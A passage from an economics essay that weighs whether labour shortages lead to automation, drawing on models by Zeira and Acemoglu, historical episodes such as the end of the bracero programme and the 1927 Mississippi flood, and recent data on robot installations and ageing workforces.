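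The threshold helps explain why the same machine can be common in one country and absent from another. Acemoglu cites the historian Mark Elvin on a sophisticated spinning wheel that people in fourteenth-century China used for hemp. According to Elvin, they later abandoned it and did not use it for cotton, largely because labour was so cheap. Zeira's earlier *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) concludes that such choices widen the productivity gap between countries.

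In the main version of Zeira's 2006 model, inventing a machine costs nothing, so a machine appears as soon as somebody would buy it. The model treats a job that is very hard to mechanise, such as an engineer's, as one for which the machine would be extremely expensive. That is convenient for studying growth, but it leaves out the difficulty of inventing a robot that can find a fault in a production line. Until such a robot is invented, firms can't adopt it, however high wages rise.

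An inventor has to pay for development before knowing whether the invention will work, and then earn the money back from many buyers. Suppose the example robot did not exist yet and 80,000 jobs in a country suited it. If workers cost $20 an hour, each robot would save its owner about $6,500 a year, or about $520 million in total. At $30 an hour, each would save about $24,500, or nearly $2 billion in total. But some of the firms will have closed or moved abroad because of the higher wage. If nearly three-quarters of the jobs have gone, the total saving is back to about $520 million, and the inventor is no better off than before wages rose.

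Evidence that expensive labour speeds up adoption is therefore weak evidence that it speeds up invention. Schiff treated the two questions separately and knew of only one empirical study of whether it speeds up invention. That study, from 1951, found little or no relation between wages and the rate of industrial research. The result is old and comes from one country. It does not rule out induced innovation, but it suggests that expensive labour could affect which inventions people make without increasing the number they make.

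Schiff also explains why a rise in the cost of workers should lead firms to buy fewer machines than a fall in the cost of machines would, even if the ratio of the two costs ends up the same. Suppose the task that costs $10 with a worker and $12 with a machine is the whole cost of a product. The firm sells 1,000 units, needs one machine for every 100 units, and sees sales move 1.5% in the opposite direction for every 1% change in price. If the cost of a worker doubles, the firm switches to machines, its price rises by 20%, sales fall to 700 units, and it needs seven machines. If the cost of a machine halves instead, the price falls by 40%, sales rise to 1,600 units, and the firm needs sixteen machines.

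### When scarcity discourages new technology

Acemoglu's answer to the question in the title of *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* depends on what the technology does to the value of an extra worker. Economists call this value the marginal product of labour, meaning the output that one more worker would add. A technology is "strongly labor saving" if improving it lowers the marginal product of labour, and "strongly labor complementary" if improving it raises the marginal product. Acemoglu proves that, under fairly general conditions, scarce labour encourages improvements of the labour-saving kind and discourages those of the complementary kind. (Hicks used "labour-saving" more loosely, for any invention that raises the marginal product of capital by a larger proportion than that of labour.)

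A workshop with ten workstations can illustrate both results. Each station earns $100 a day if somebody works at it, and each worker costs $40 a day. A robot cell that costs $300 a day can run any five of the stations.

If the workshop has ten workers, the robot cell would replace five of them and save $200 a day in wages, which is less than its $300 cost. If the workshop can find only five workers, the cell fills the five empty stations and brings in $500 a day, so scarcity makes it worth buying. Before the purchase, a sixth worker would have added $100 a day. Afterwards, a sixth worker would add nothing because every station is already running, which makes the cell strongly labour saving.

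Now suppose the workshop can instead buy software that guides people through their jobs, makes each of them 20% more productive, and costs $150 a day for the whole workshop. With ten workers, the software brings in an extra $200 a day and is worth buying, but with five it brings in only $100 and is not. The software raises the value of an extra worker from $100 to $120, so it is strongly labour complementary, and losing half the workers has made the workshop less advanced.

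Acemoglu gives a more formal example in which technology shifts tasks from labour to capital. When a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 units, employment falls by about half and the index of technology rises from 0.75 to 0.80. Total output can rise despite the fall in employment.

In models where machines take over workers' tasks, such as Zeira's, technology tends to save labour, so scarce labour encourages it. But in most standard models of economic growth, better technology makes workers more productive, so scarce labour slows progress. Acemoglu notes that wages have risen along with technology for a very long time, which might suggest that technology mainly complements labour, but he also shows that labour-saving technology can raise wages in the long run. He leaves open the empirical question of which kind is more common, and the answer may differ between periods and industries.

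A fully autonomous factory is a clear case of labour-saving technology, so Acemoglu's result favours the claim. A near-autonomous factory replaces operators but makes a good technician more valuable, because one technician keeps a whole hall of machines running. A shortage of operators should therefore encourage firms to build such factories, while a shortage of technicians should discourage them. An ageing country may well have both shortages, and whether firms build would then depend largely on which was worse.

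### What else a firm can do

A firm that cannot find workers at the usual wage has at least six alternatives to automation. The table lists what must be true for automation to be the better choice.

| Instead of automating, the firm could | Automating is better if |
|---|---|
| Move abroad | robots cost less than foreign workers plus freight, tariffs and the cost of moving |
| Bring in workers | robots cost less than the newcomers' wages, recruitment and housing, or the government refuses visas |
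| Redesign the product | robots pay for themselves on the hours of work that remain |
| Raise prices | robots cost less than the dearer workers, after the cost of switching |
| Produce less | the orders that the firm would turn away earn more than the robots cost |
| Close | the automated plant earns more than the owner could get by selling up and investing elsewhere |

Moving production abroad competes with automation more strongly for some products than for others. Suppose robots at home could do all the work for $16.40 an hour, foreign workers cost $8 an hour, and other costs are equal. The shirt in the earlier example takes half an hour to make, so making it abroad saves $4.20. Its whole production cost there is only $8, so freight and tariffs would have to add more than half to that before robots were the better choice. A car in the earlier car plant takes about 29 hours of work, so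 making it abroad saves about $240, which a 1% tariff on a $30,000 car would cancel. Labour scarcity is therefore more likely to send shirt-making abroad and to bring robots into car plants, even though labour is a much larger share of the cost of a shirt.

A firm can hire migrants for a season, but the example robot costs its owner about $15,800 a year in repayments and interest even if it stands idle. A canning factory that is busy for three months a year would need a far cheaper robot than a factory that runs all year.

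Redesigning a product can reduce the savings from automation or make automation easier. If a product takes half an hour to assemble and workers cost $30 an hour, robots at $16.40 an hour save $6.80 a unit. If engineers first cut the work to twenty minutes, the robots save only about $4.50. But a product with fewer screws and no loose cables is also easier for a robot to assemble, so the redesign may make automation possible.

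A firm that can raise its prices to cover higher wages still gains by automating if the machine is cheaper than the workers. But it has less reason to hurry, and Schiff expected its incentive to automate to be weaker.

Low-paid industries can have many unfilled jobs but little demand for robots. If an hour of work earns a firm $12 after materials, the firm will advertise for workers at $10 but will not pay $16.40 for a robot to do the same work. If it can't find workers, it will turn orders away, and the vacancy will stay open or disappear.

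Old plants are more likely to close. An owner who has already paid for the equipment can keep it running as long as sales cover wages, materials and other running costs. Geoffrey Harcourt's *Pay Policy Accumulation and Productivity* draws on Salter's work to argue that the level and growth of wages help to determine how much old machinery stays in use. When wages rise, the oldest plants are the first to lose money. The owner must then decide whether to build a modern plant in the same place, and the new plant has to earn back its purchase price. If it cannot, the owner has no reason to build it, and higher wages leave the country with fewer machines.

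### Where workers can hardly be had at any price

If scarce labour were enough to produce autonomous factories, they should have appeared first in places where people can hardly work at all, such as space. In 2021 NASA's price for commercial users of the International Space Station was $130,000 for an hour of an astronaut's time. At that price, a robot that cost $50 million to build and launch, and worked as fast as an astronaut, would pay for itself in under 400 hours of work.

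Satellites and space probes run for years with nobody aboard, though people on the ground control them. They mostly collect and send signals, which requires few moving parts and no deliveries of material. Nobody has built a factory in space that mines its own materials and makes goods from them without people.

In 1980 a group of engineers and scientists designed an autonomous Moon factory for NASA that would dig up lunar soil, refine it and make the parts for a copy of itself. It would have started with about 100 tonnes of equipment sent from Earth. NASA never built it. Engineers did not have machines that could make nearly all of their own parts, as the design required, and the factory would have had few customers for anything else it made. The lack of workers on the Moon did not solve either problem.

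*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that Raj Reddy, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, lectured on self-replicating systems after hearing about the study. In 1995 Reddy expected systems that could replicate 95% of themselves to be within technological reach in twenty years, but no factory could do this by 2015.

At radioactive sites and in the deep sea, engineers mostly chose to move the worker out of danger. Nuclear laboratories have used remote manipulators since the 1940s. The operator stands behind thick shielding and moves a pair of handles, and a pair of mechanical arms on the other side copies the movements. Offshore oil companies use underwater vehicles with arms and cameras at depths that divers cannot reach, and pilots steer them from a ship. Both kinds of machine still take up about as much of a person's time as doing the work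 by hand, and often more.

Ordinary factories could do the same, with operators in a low-wage country. The example robot costs about $20,400 a year, excluding computing and supervision. If an operator abroad controls it for all 4,000 hours at $3 an hour, and it still works at half of human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $18, slightly more than the $16.40 for the robot that runs on AI. With an operator at $8 an hour, the cost is about $29, just below the $30 for a local worker. A rich country that ran out of factory workers could therefore fill its factories with robots and still depend on cheap human labour abroad.

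## What happened when employers lost cheap workers

Several times in the last century, a government or a natural disaster took cheap workers away from some employers but not others. Economists have used these episodes to test whether employers turn to machines when workers are scarce. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in places that lost many workers and subtracts the change in places that lost few over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, but it cannot measure what happened to the country as a whole. The best-studied episodes took place on American farms, so the findings apply only partly to factories.

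### The end of the bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, agreements with Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican labourers, known as braceros, on contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. The programme grew to supply almost half a million workers a year. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The aim was to get American farm workers more jobs and better pay.

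*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compiles government records of where braceros worked and groups the states by how much they relied on these workers. In six states, including California and Texas, Mexicans made up more than 20% of seasonal farm workers in 1955. Other states had fewer braceros or none.

If farmers had kept growing the same crops with the same equipment, farm wages should have risen by about 12% in a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce. If farmers had only bought more of the equipment they already used, the rise should have been about 3%. Clemens and colleagues reject both predictions. After 1964, wages in the six states with the most braceros rose no faster than in states with few, and more slowly than in states with none. American workers did not get more of the seasonal jobs either.

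Wages may have stayed flat because employers could already buy machines to do the work. If harvesting by hand and by machine cost about the same per tonne, a grower who runs short of workers will buy a machine rather than offer higher pay. The wage at which the two methods cost the same therefore acts as a ceiling, and a labour shortage can lead to mechanisation without any rise in recorded wages.

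Tomato harvesting machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the harvest per worker, but few California growers bought them while they could hire braceros. Once the bracero programme ended, they adopted the machines very quickly. Growers in Ohio, who were not affected by the change, did not make the same switch.

Growers of lettuce, strawberries and asparagus had no comparable machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues compared the output of nine crops in states that had relied on braceros with output in other states. Harvesters existed for tomatoes and cotton, and output of both fell modestly and soon recovered. Sugar-beet growers could mechanise only part of the work, and their output fell further and for longer. Five of the six crops without a suitable machine had large and lasting declines.

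These growers all lost the same kind of worker in the same year. Whether they mechanised or grew less depended mainly on whether somebody had already invented the machine they needed.

Farmers do not seem to have kept wages flat by replacing the braceros with unauthorised migrants. Officials registered more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as having returned to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years. Congressional votes also suggest that farm lobbies still wanted the programme, rather than letting it die because machines had made it unnecessary. Support collapsed among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros, while representatives of states that did rely on them backed the programme to the end. The evidence about machines is thinner than the evidence about wages because it comes from only a few crops, and Clemens and colleagues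 call it suggestive.

### Inventing a machine after the workers have gone

The tomato growers bought a machine that already existed. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) examines whether the loss of the braceros also led people to invent new machines. San searched the text of American patents for the names of 16 crops and found 2,563 patents from 1948 to 1985 for harvesting and mowing technology. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour in 1964 ranged from 55% for lettuce to 2% for tobacco. If scarcity encourages invention, patents for crops like lettuce should have increased more than patents for crops like tobacco.

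After the programme ended, a crop gained 3.3% more patents a year for each additional percentage point of foreign workers in its workforce, or 2.3% more when San weighted patents by how often later ones cited them. The average crop had received about four patents a year before 1965, so a crop whose foreign share was 16 points higher would have gained almost three more a year.

The increase peaked within three or four years, which suggests that some of the inventions were nearly ready. It then lasted for at least 15 years, so inventors must also have started new projects. They concentrated on the work that used the most labour. The effect was strong for harvesting, which took about half the hours, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for cultivating and working the soil.

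Sixteen crops is a small sample, and the crops that used Mexican workers might have gained more patents anyway. San checked the second possibility by using only the part of each crop's share of foreign workers that could be predicted from its distance to Mexico, and found a somewhat larger effect.

Patents did not always lead to machines that growers used. Lettuce had lost the largest share of its workers, which gave inventors the strongest incentive, yet crews still cut most American head lettuce by hand. Sixty years of scarcer labour have not produced a machine that growers prefer. The end of cheap labour may likewise fail to produce a robot electrician.

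Farm owners also ended up poorer. San found that the price of farmland, a measure of expected profits, fell permanently in the counties most exposed to the programme's end, relative to other counties in the states that had used braceros. New machines made up for only part of the loss.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu traced the flood's effects over a longer period, more than forty years. Before the flood, white planters in the lower Mississippi valley grew cotton with poorly paid Black labourers and sharecroppers. When the levees broke, many of these workers ended up in refugee camps that local planters controlled, where guards beat some of those who tried to leave. Large numbers left the region anyway.

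In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) compared flooded counties with dry ones in the same state that had been similar before the flood. Their sample covered 163 counties in four states. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by about 14% in flooded counties relative to dry ones, and it did not recover for decades. White newcomers made up for much of the loss, so total population hardly changed, and planters who had lost their cheapest workers could still hire others.

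Employers in the flooded counties mechanised slowly. In 1930 the value of their farm equipment was about what a comparison with dry counties would predict. By 1940 it was 46–81% above the predicted value, depending on which county characteristics the estimate controls for, and by 1970 it was more than double. The early investment included few tractors, with only about 0.04 more per farm than predicted in 1940. The large increases in farm size came in the 1950s and 1960s, when mechanical cotton pickers were becoming available.

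Most of the extra investment came after 1930, when planters had already replaced the equipment, mules and horses they lost in the flood. This suggests that they were not just replacing destroyed machines with better ones. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties near other large southern rivers, which had not flooded in 1927, and found no similar change. By the 1950s, though, so much else was happening in southern farming that the differences are harder to attribute to the flood.

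Land values did not jump after the flood, as they would have if buyers had expected mechanised farms to be more profitable. Planters had tried hard to keep their workers and turned to machines as a second choice, so they presumably did not expect higher profits either.

### Factories that found other workers

In the 1920s the American government cut immigration from Europe and set much tighter limits on southern and eastern Europe than on the north and west. An area with many Italians therefore lost more of its expected newcomers than one with many Germans. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to compare 460 local labour markets, some of them industrial.

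City employers replaced the immigrants kept out by the quotas with other people. For every 100 residents, an urban area that lost 1.5 immigrants gained about 2.6 other newcomers. Roughly a quarter of these newcomers came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean, which the quotas did not cover, and most of the rest came from elsewhere in the United States. Across 246 cities, factories used no more horsepower per worker in places more affected by the quotas. Average factory pay rose by about 1% for each percentage-point fall in the foreign-born share, but this estimate is only marginally significant.

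Farms and mines did not attract replacement workers. Farmers shifted from hay and corn to wheat, which needed less labour, while petrol-driven tractors were becoming a practical way to cultivate grain. Mine owners had no equivalent, because mechanisation did not arrive until the 1940s and their workers still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand. The mines lost workers, and their capital per worker also fell. The mining evidence is the weakest part of the study because the figures exist only for whole states. The contrast between wheat and mining resembles the one between tomatoes and lettuce forty years later.

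The result for cities fits the case for autonomous factories least well, because this is the only one of these episodes in which factories lost cheap workers, and they didn't respond by buying machines. But a city can recruit from the rest of the country, which isn't possible for a country whose whole workforce is shrinking. The quotas are therefore weak evidence of what factories would do if there were nobody left to recruit.

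The economist Harry Jerome had examined several hundred plants by 1927 but could not say with certainty that the immigration quotas had caused any marked change in machinery (quoted in Abramitzky et al.). He thought the improvements had begun earlier, during the boom after the First World War.

*Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) examined the opposite case, in which factories gained cheap workers. During the 1980s and 1990s, immigrants with little schooling settled in some American cities much more than in others. Lewis found that metalworking and equipment plants in the cities that received more of these immigrants adopted significantly less automation machinery per unit of output than plants elsewhere. Both groups of plants had started with similar plans to adopt it, which makes it less likely that the immigrants had gone to cities whose factories were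 already old-fashioned.

*Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, an earlier version of the work, used surveys of the same kinds of plant from 1988 and 1993. The gap in automation appeared even between plants in the same narrow industry, so differences in what they made could not fully explain it. Lewis also estimates that a plant adopts about 6% less machinery for each additional percentage point of high-school dropouts in its workforce.

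This is the best evidence that cheap labour has held back automation in factories, and it supports that part of the case for autonomous factories. It concerns machines such as numerically controlled tools, which replaced the least skilled workers but made moderately skilled workers more useful. If a plant using these machines lost its least skilled workers, it would buy more of the machines and look for more people to run them.

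Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) used data on immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930 to estimate that, before about 1890, manufacturing capital complemented low-skilled workers even more than skilled ones. A shortage of low-skilled workers in that period would therefore have made many machines less worth buying, as Acemoglu's model predicts for technology that raises the value of an extra worker.

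### Robots, wages and ageing

Industrial robots are closer than tractors to the machines in an autonomous factory. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tested whether ageing leads countries to adopt more robots, on the theory that ageing creates a shortage of the middle-aged workers who do most manual factory work. They found that countries that were ageing faster adopted more robots and produced more automation inventions. Ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

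Robots cannot have caused the ageing, because a country's age structure mostly depends on how many children people had decades ago. But Germany, Japan and South Korea also have large car or electronics industries, which buy most of the world's robots, so industry mix may explain some of the link between ageing and robots. Comparisons within a country reduce this problem, and MIT News reports that American metropolitan areas that are ageing faster also invest more in robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the response was strongest in industries that relied heavily on middle-aged workers and in those where more of the work could be automated. Ageing therefore seems to have increased the use of robots mainly where they could already do the work.

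Higher wages are also linked to automation in China, where local governments set minimum wages and raise them at different times. Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor Costs and the Adoption of Robots in China*, found that firms became more likely to import robots as their local minimum wage rose. The data cover only imports, so they miss robots made in China, which now make up most of those sold there.

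Two studies of patents extend San's result to manufacturing. In *Induced Automation* (2021), Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues worked out where each machinery maker sold its products and what low-skilled workers earned there. When those wages rose by 1%, the firm's automation patents rose by 2–5%, but its other machinery patents did not. After Germany's labour-market reforms of the early 2000s made workers cheaper or easier to hire, foreign firms that depended on German customers produced fewer automation inventions.

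The second study, *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024), examines a German policy that assigned ethnic German immigrants to particular regions. It found that inventors in regions that received more immigrants produced fewer automation patents. The effect was clearest about two years after the immigrants arrived, and in industries that employed many low-skilled workers. Because officials chose where the immigrants went, the result is less likely to reflect immigrants moving to places where automation was already slowing.

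Taken literally, an elasticity of 2–5 means that a 10% rise in low-skilled wages would increase automation patents by 20–60%, which is a large effect. A rise of that size in a single country would have a smaller effect, because machine makers sell to many countries and respond to wages in all of them. The studies also do not show how many of the patents led to machines that cut a factory's staff, or by how much.

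### Why China installs the most robots

China buys more industrial robots than any other country, although a factory worker there costs perhaps $8 an hour and an American or German one costs more than $40. This suggests that high wages are not the main reason to buy robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 new ones that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China, about 38,500 in the United States and fewer than 25,000 in Germany.

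Much of China's lead comes from its size. The last column of the table divides each country's installations by a rounded estimate of its manufacturing workforce, so the figures are approximate.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Manufacturing workers | Installed per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, narrow count of workers | 354,000 | 37 million | 96 |
| China, broad count of workers | 354,000 | 100 million | 35 |
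| United States | 38,500 | 12.6 million | 31 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 10 million | 36 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 4.4 million | 68 |
| Germany | 25,000 | 7.5 million | 33 |
| India | 10,500 | 60 million | 2 |

The two rows for China differ because there is no single agreed number of Chinese factory workers. The narrow count leaves out tens of millions of people in private firms. A widely quoted ranking of robot density, the number of robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers, is based on roughly this count. It put China at 470 in 2023, ahead of Germany at 429 and the United States at 295. China had about 1.75 million robots at the time, so the figure implies only 37 million workers. With 100 million workers, the density would be about 175, well below the American figure.

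The broad count of workers is better here because it includes private firms, which can use robots too. On that count, China installs robots at about the same rate per worker as the United States, Germany and Japan. That rate still needs explaining, because Chinese workers cost about a fifth as much as American or German ones. India has even lower wages, and its installation rate is much closer to what we would expect from wages alone.

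Industry mix explains part of it. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that Chinese electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, together 72% of the total. These industries make large numbers of rigid parts to close tolerances. Robots suit that work well and can pay for themselves by improving quality as well as by saving wages. A country with the same average wage but more clothing factories would buy far fewer robots.

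Chinese car makers installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, while installations in food and drink fell by 37% and in textiles by 92%. Wages in these industries cannot have moved nearly that far apart in a year, so wage changes alone cannot explain the differences. In Brazil, total installations rose by 38%, although installations outside the car industry fell overall. The International Federation of Robotics thinks the most likely cause of Brazil's increase was investment by Chinese car manufacturers.

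Robots are also cheaper to buy and install in China. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots sold there in 2025, and the engineers who fit them into production lines earn less than American engineers. The general-purpose robot in the earlier example broke even at a wage of $16.40 an hour. If buying the robot and fitting it into a production line each cost half as much in China, and its supervisor costs $8 an hour, the break-even wage falls to about $8.80. The ratio of wages to machine costs in China could therefore be much closer to the American ratio than a comparison of wages alone suggests.

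Large plants lower the cost per robot further because they spread the engineering over more robots. A firm can also design a new factory around robots instead of fitting them into an old one. China has been opening large car and electronics plants faster than Europe has. A European firm may therefore have no new production line to automate, even if it could save more per worker.

Government policy probably also matters, but its effect is hard to measure. Jane Heffner, the federation's president, credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago and has now built into its plan for 2026–2030. Local governments have also subsidised purchases, which can lead a firm to automate before its workers become expensive. But the strategy covered the whole country, so there are no regions without it to compare. Chinese wages were also rising and the country's car industry was growing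 over the same years. Popa notes that the federation represents robot makers and that Heffner works for one, so neither is a neutral judge of how well these policies have worked.

Scarce labour does not guarantee growing demand for robots either. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations, but its robot installations fell by 19% in 2025, and the federation does not expect a major recovery soon. South Korea's installations have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019. Ageing may well explain why both countries already have so many robots, but a single year's orders depend heavily on when car and chip makers decide to invest.

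The federation expects worldwide robot installations to grow about 7.5% a year from 2025, reaching 806,000 in 2029. Its reasons include demographic change and new factories in high-wage countries. Even if the forecast proves too low, it is a forecast of firms adding robots to plants that still have workers.

### How much labour the machines replaced

In all these episodes, employers lost only some of their workers and mechanised only some of their tasks. Foreign workers on the bracero programme made up about 11% of seasonal farm labour in 1964. The tomato harvester doubled output per worker, so growers who adopted it still needed about half their workers for the same harvest. Replacing mules with tractors cut the labour needed to grow cotton by about 30%, according to a 1933 estimate that Hornbeck and Naidu cite, but workers still picked the cotton by hand.

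The employers presumably mechanised the easiest tasks first, so how they responded to losing a tenth of their workers is a poor guide to how they would respond to losing all of them.

Even the most automated countries employ many factory workers. In 2023 South Korea had more robots per manufacturing worker than any other country, with about one robot for every ten workers.

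## Whether cheap human labour is really running out

South Korea's factory workers are getting older, and few young people are growing up to replace them. If this happened everywhere, employers could no longer recruit other workers the way American city employers did in the 1920s. Several large industrial countries face a steep fall in their working-age population, but other countries face a steep rise. AI may also add to the supply of manual workers before it replaces them.

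### Fewer people of working age, but not everywhere

The table gives the number of people aged 15–64, rounded from projections by the United Nations, Eurostat and national statistics offices.

| | 2024 | 2050 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 985 million | 745 million | −24% |
| Japan | 74 million | 55 million | −26% |
| South Korea | 36 million | 24 million | −33% |
| European Union | 287 million | 255 million | −11% |
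| India | 990 million | 1,130 million | +14% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 690 million | 1,350 million | +96% |

China matters most because it has the most factory workers. At the end of 2025 it had 851 million people of working age, which it defines as 16–59, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. BOFIT's *China’s birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin, puts the drop from a year earlier at 6.6 million. At the end of 2015 China had 911 million, and the World Economic Forum's *How will China's shrinking working-age population affect growth?* (2016) called that year's drop of 4.9 million a record.

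The number of new workers in China will fall much further. The country has 230 million children under 16, or about 14.4 million for each year of age, but it had only 7.9 million births in 2025. The group that turns 16 in 2041 will therefore be little more than half the size of the average one-year age group among today's children.

However, a country's labour force need not shrink when its working-age population does. Japan's population aged 15–64 has fallen by more than 13 million since 1995, yet its labour force reached a record of almost 70 million in 2024 because more women and older people took jobs. Most of those jobs were outside manufacturing, where employment has fallen from over 15 million in the early 1990s to about 10 million now. China has also begun to keep older people in work by raising its retirement ages. Over fifteen years, the age will rise from 60 to 63 for men and from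 50 to 55 for women in manual jobs.

### Dearer workers and reluctant ones

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated the hourly cost of a Chinese factory worker at $0.57 in 2002 and $1.74 in 2009, and it is now perhaps $8. Much of the rise came while workers were still arriving from the countryside in large numbers and output per worker was growing fast, so it reflects China's development as well as any shortage of labour.

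Chinese workers earn $8 an hour, close to the $8.80 wage at which the example robot breaks even for a Chinese factory that buys it. If their pay rises by 4% a year and the robot's cost stays the same, their wage will pass that level in two or three years. The International Federation of Robotics expects labour shortages to help Chinese robot installations grow by 5–10% a year until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

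Young people are also less likely, and perhaps less willing, to work in factories. The average age of China's rural migrants, who staff most of its assembly lines, rose from 34 in 2008 to 43 in 2024. The share of them working in manufacturing fell from 36% in 2011 to 28% in 2024. Beijing Review (2026) reports that enrolment in higher education reached 60.8% of the usual age group in 2024, and few graduates want to work on an assembly line. In August 2025, nearly 19% of Chinese people aged 16–24 who were not students and wanted work could not find it, even though factories complained that they could not recruit.

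CGTN (2026) takes the 357 million people who have moved within China as a sign that workers are still mobile. The 2020 census counted 376 million such people, so this supply of workers seems to be shrinking too.

Americans are similarly more likely to favour factory work for others than for themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, 80% said the country would be better off if more people worked in manufacturing, but only 25% said they themselves would be better off in a factory job.

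Pay explains some of the shortage. Production workers in American manufacturing used to earn more than the average private-sector worker and now earn less. Young people who turn down factory jobs may have better offers, in which case higher wages would attract some of them and reduce the shortage. The shortage is still real, because many factories could not pay those wages and stay in business.

### What American robot orders show

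Companies in North America ordered about 11,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, Davies reported in the Financial Times in November. Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid maker Agility, told the newspaper that many manufacturers see the shortage of workers as a threat to their existence. Older people who do repetitive manual work are retiring, younger ones do not want the jobs, and the government is trying to bring more production home. Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, which collects the order figures, made a similar argument in a speech in Beijing in August, which Wallstreetcn published. He asked who would do dirty, tiring and dangerous jobs once the baby boomers had retired.

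Johnson sells robots and Burnstein represents companies that do, so their explanation should be checked against the orders. O'Shei (2026), in *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly*, breaks down the quarter's total of 10,989 by industry. Orders from semiconductor and electronics firms rose by 97.6% and from makers of car parts by 90.4%, but orders from car manufacturers rose by only 7.5%. ManufacturingTomorrow's *Robot Orders Accelerate in Q3 as Automation Becomes a Strategic Imperative* (2025) reports that a year earlier, orders from food and consumer goods companies had risen by 105% and from car manufacturers by 68%. The supply of workers cannot have changed that abruptly from one industry to the next. New production lines and new car models are a more likely cause of the swings.

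The quarter also followed a first half of 2026 in which companies ordered 17,995 robots, only 2% more than in the first half of 2025, according to I-Connect007. Over the first nine months, orders were therefore about 10% higher than a year earlier.

Fortune (2022) gave the same explanation for record robot orders, attributing them to a labour shortage after the pandemic. Orders then fell 30%, from about 44,000 that year to about 31,000 the next, although the workforce was no younger. They were still below the 2022 record in the twelve months to September 2026, at about 39,300, including the 10,325 that The Robot Report gives for the last quarter of 2025. Orders in Japan also fluctuate. After the fall in 2025, shipments to Japanese customers were up 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to JARA's *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), the robot makers' own statistics.

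At the current rate, robots will not replace many people soon. If all those 39,300 robots went to American factories and each did the work of three people, they would replace about 118,000 workers a year, less than 1% of the country's manufacturing workforce. Some went to Canada and Mexico, and some replaced older robots.

Labour scarcity probably raises the long-run level of American orders, but it is a poor explanation of orders in a single quarter. Most firms are trying to get more out of the buildings they have, not rushing to build new plants. Davies reports that spending on factory construction has fallen since 2025 and that manufacturing employment has hardly changed.

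### Where cheap workers remain

According to the table, India and sub-Saharan Africa will gain about 800 million people of working age by 2050, while China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union will lose about 300 million, so a shortage of workers in China does not mean a worldwide shortage.

Many of the others cost far less than Chinese workers. A factory worker costs very roughly $3 an hour in Vietnam, and often less in India. In December 2023, Bangladesh set its minimum wage for garment workers at 12,500 taka a month, or about 50 cents an hour for a 48-hour week. Even the most improved version of the example robot, at $2.60 per hour of human work, would cost more than a Bangladeshi sewing-machine operator on that wage. Todd's much later robot, at about 80 cents, would come close to the operator's cost if it needed almost no supervision.

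Low-wage labour can still be expensive per unit of output. Ethiopia is the standard example. In 2019 researchers at New York University's Stern business school found that garment workers there earned a base wage of about $26 a month, the lowest in the industry worldwide. But output per worker was also very low, and factories were replacing their entire workforce about once a year. PVH, an American clothing company which had been the main foreign backer of the country's best-known industrial park, closed its factory there in 2021, when civil war was threatening Ethiopia's tariff-free access to the American market. A robot that costs more per hour than an Ethiopian worker may still be a better investment if it is reliable.

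Production has nonetheless been moving out of China. China supplied almost 22% of American goods imports in 2017 and just over 13% in 2024. Over the same years, American imports from Vietnam roughly tripled, to about $137 billion. These figures exaggerate the shift, because Vietnamese factories assemble many parts made by Chinese workers.

Vietnam is too small to take over China's manufacturing. It has about 12 million manufacturing workers, compared with about 100 million in China by a broad count. If a tenth of China's factory jobs moved there, Vietnam would have to almost double its factory workforce, and wages would rise sharply. Only India and Africa have enough people, and they would need much better ports, power supplies and networks of parts makers. Building these could take decades, which leaves time for robots to improve.

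Governments can also bring workers to the factories. Japan had 2.3 million foreign workers in October 2024, about 250,000 more than a year earlier. About a quarter of the 2.3 million worked in manufacturing. Japan's working-age population fell by only 224,000 over that year, and would have fallen by about twice as much without immigration. South Korea set a quota of 165,000 visas for foreign workers in low-skilled jobs in 2024, then cut it to 130,000 for 2025. These numbers depend more on politics than on population. In September 2025, US immigration officers arrested about 475 people, most of them South Koreans, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many had come to install the automated plant's equipment, so the raid delayed the project.

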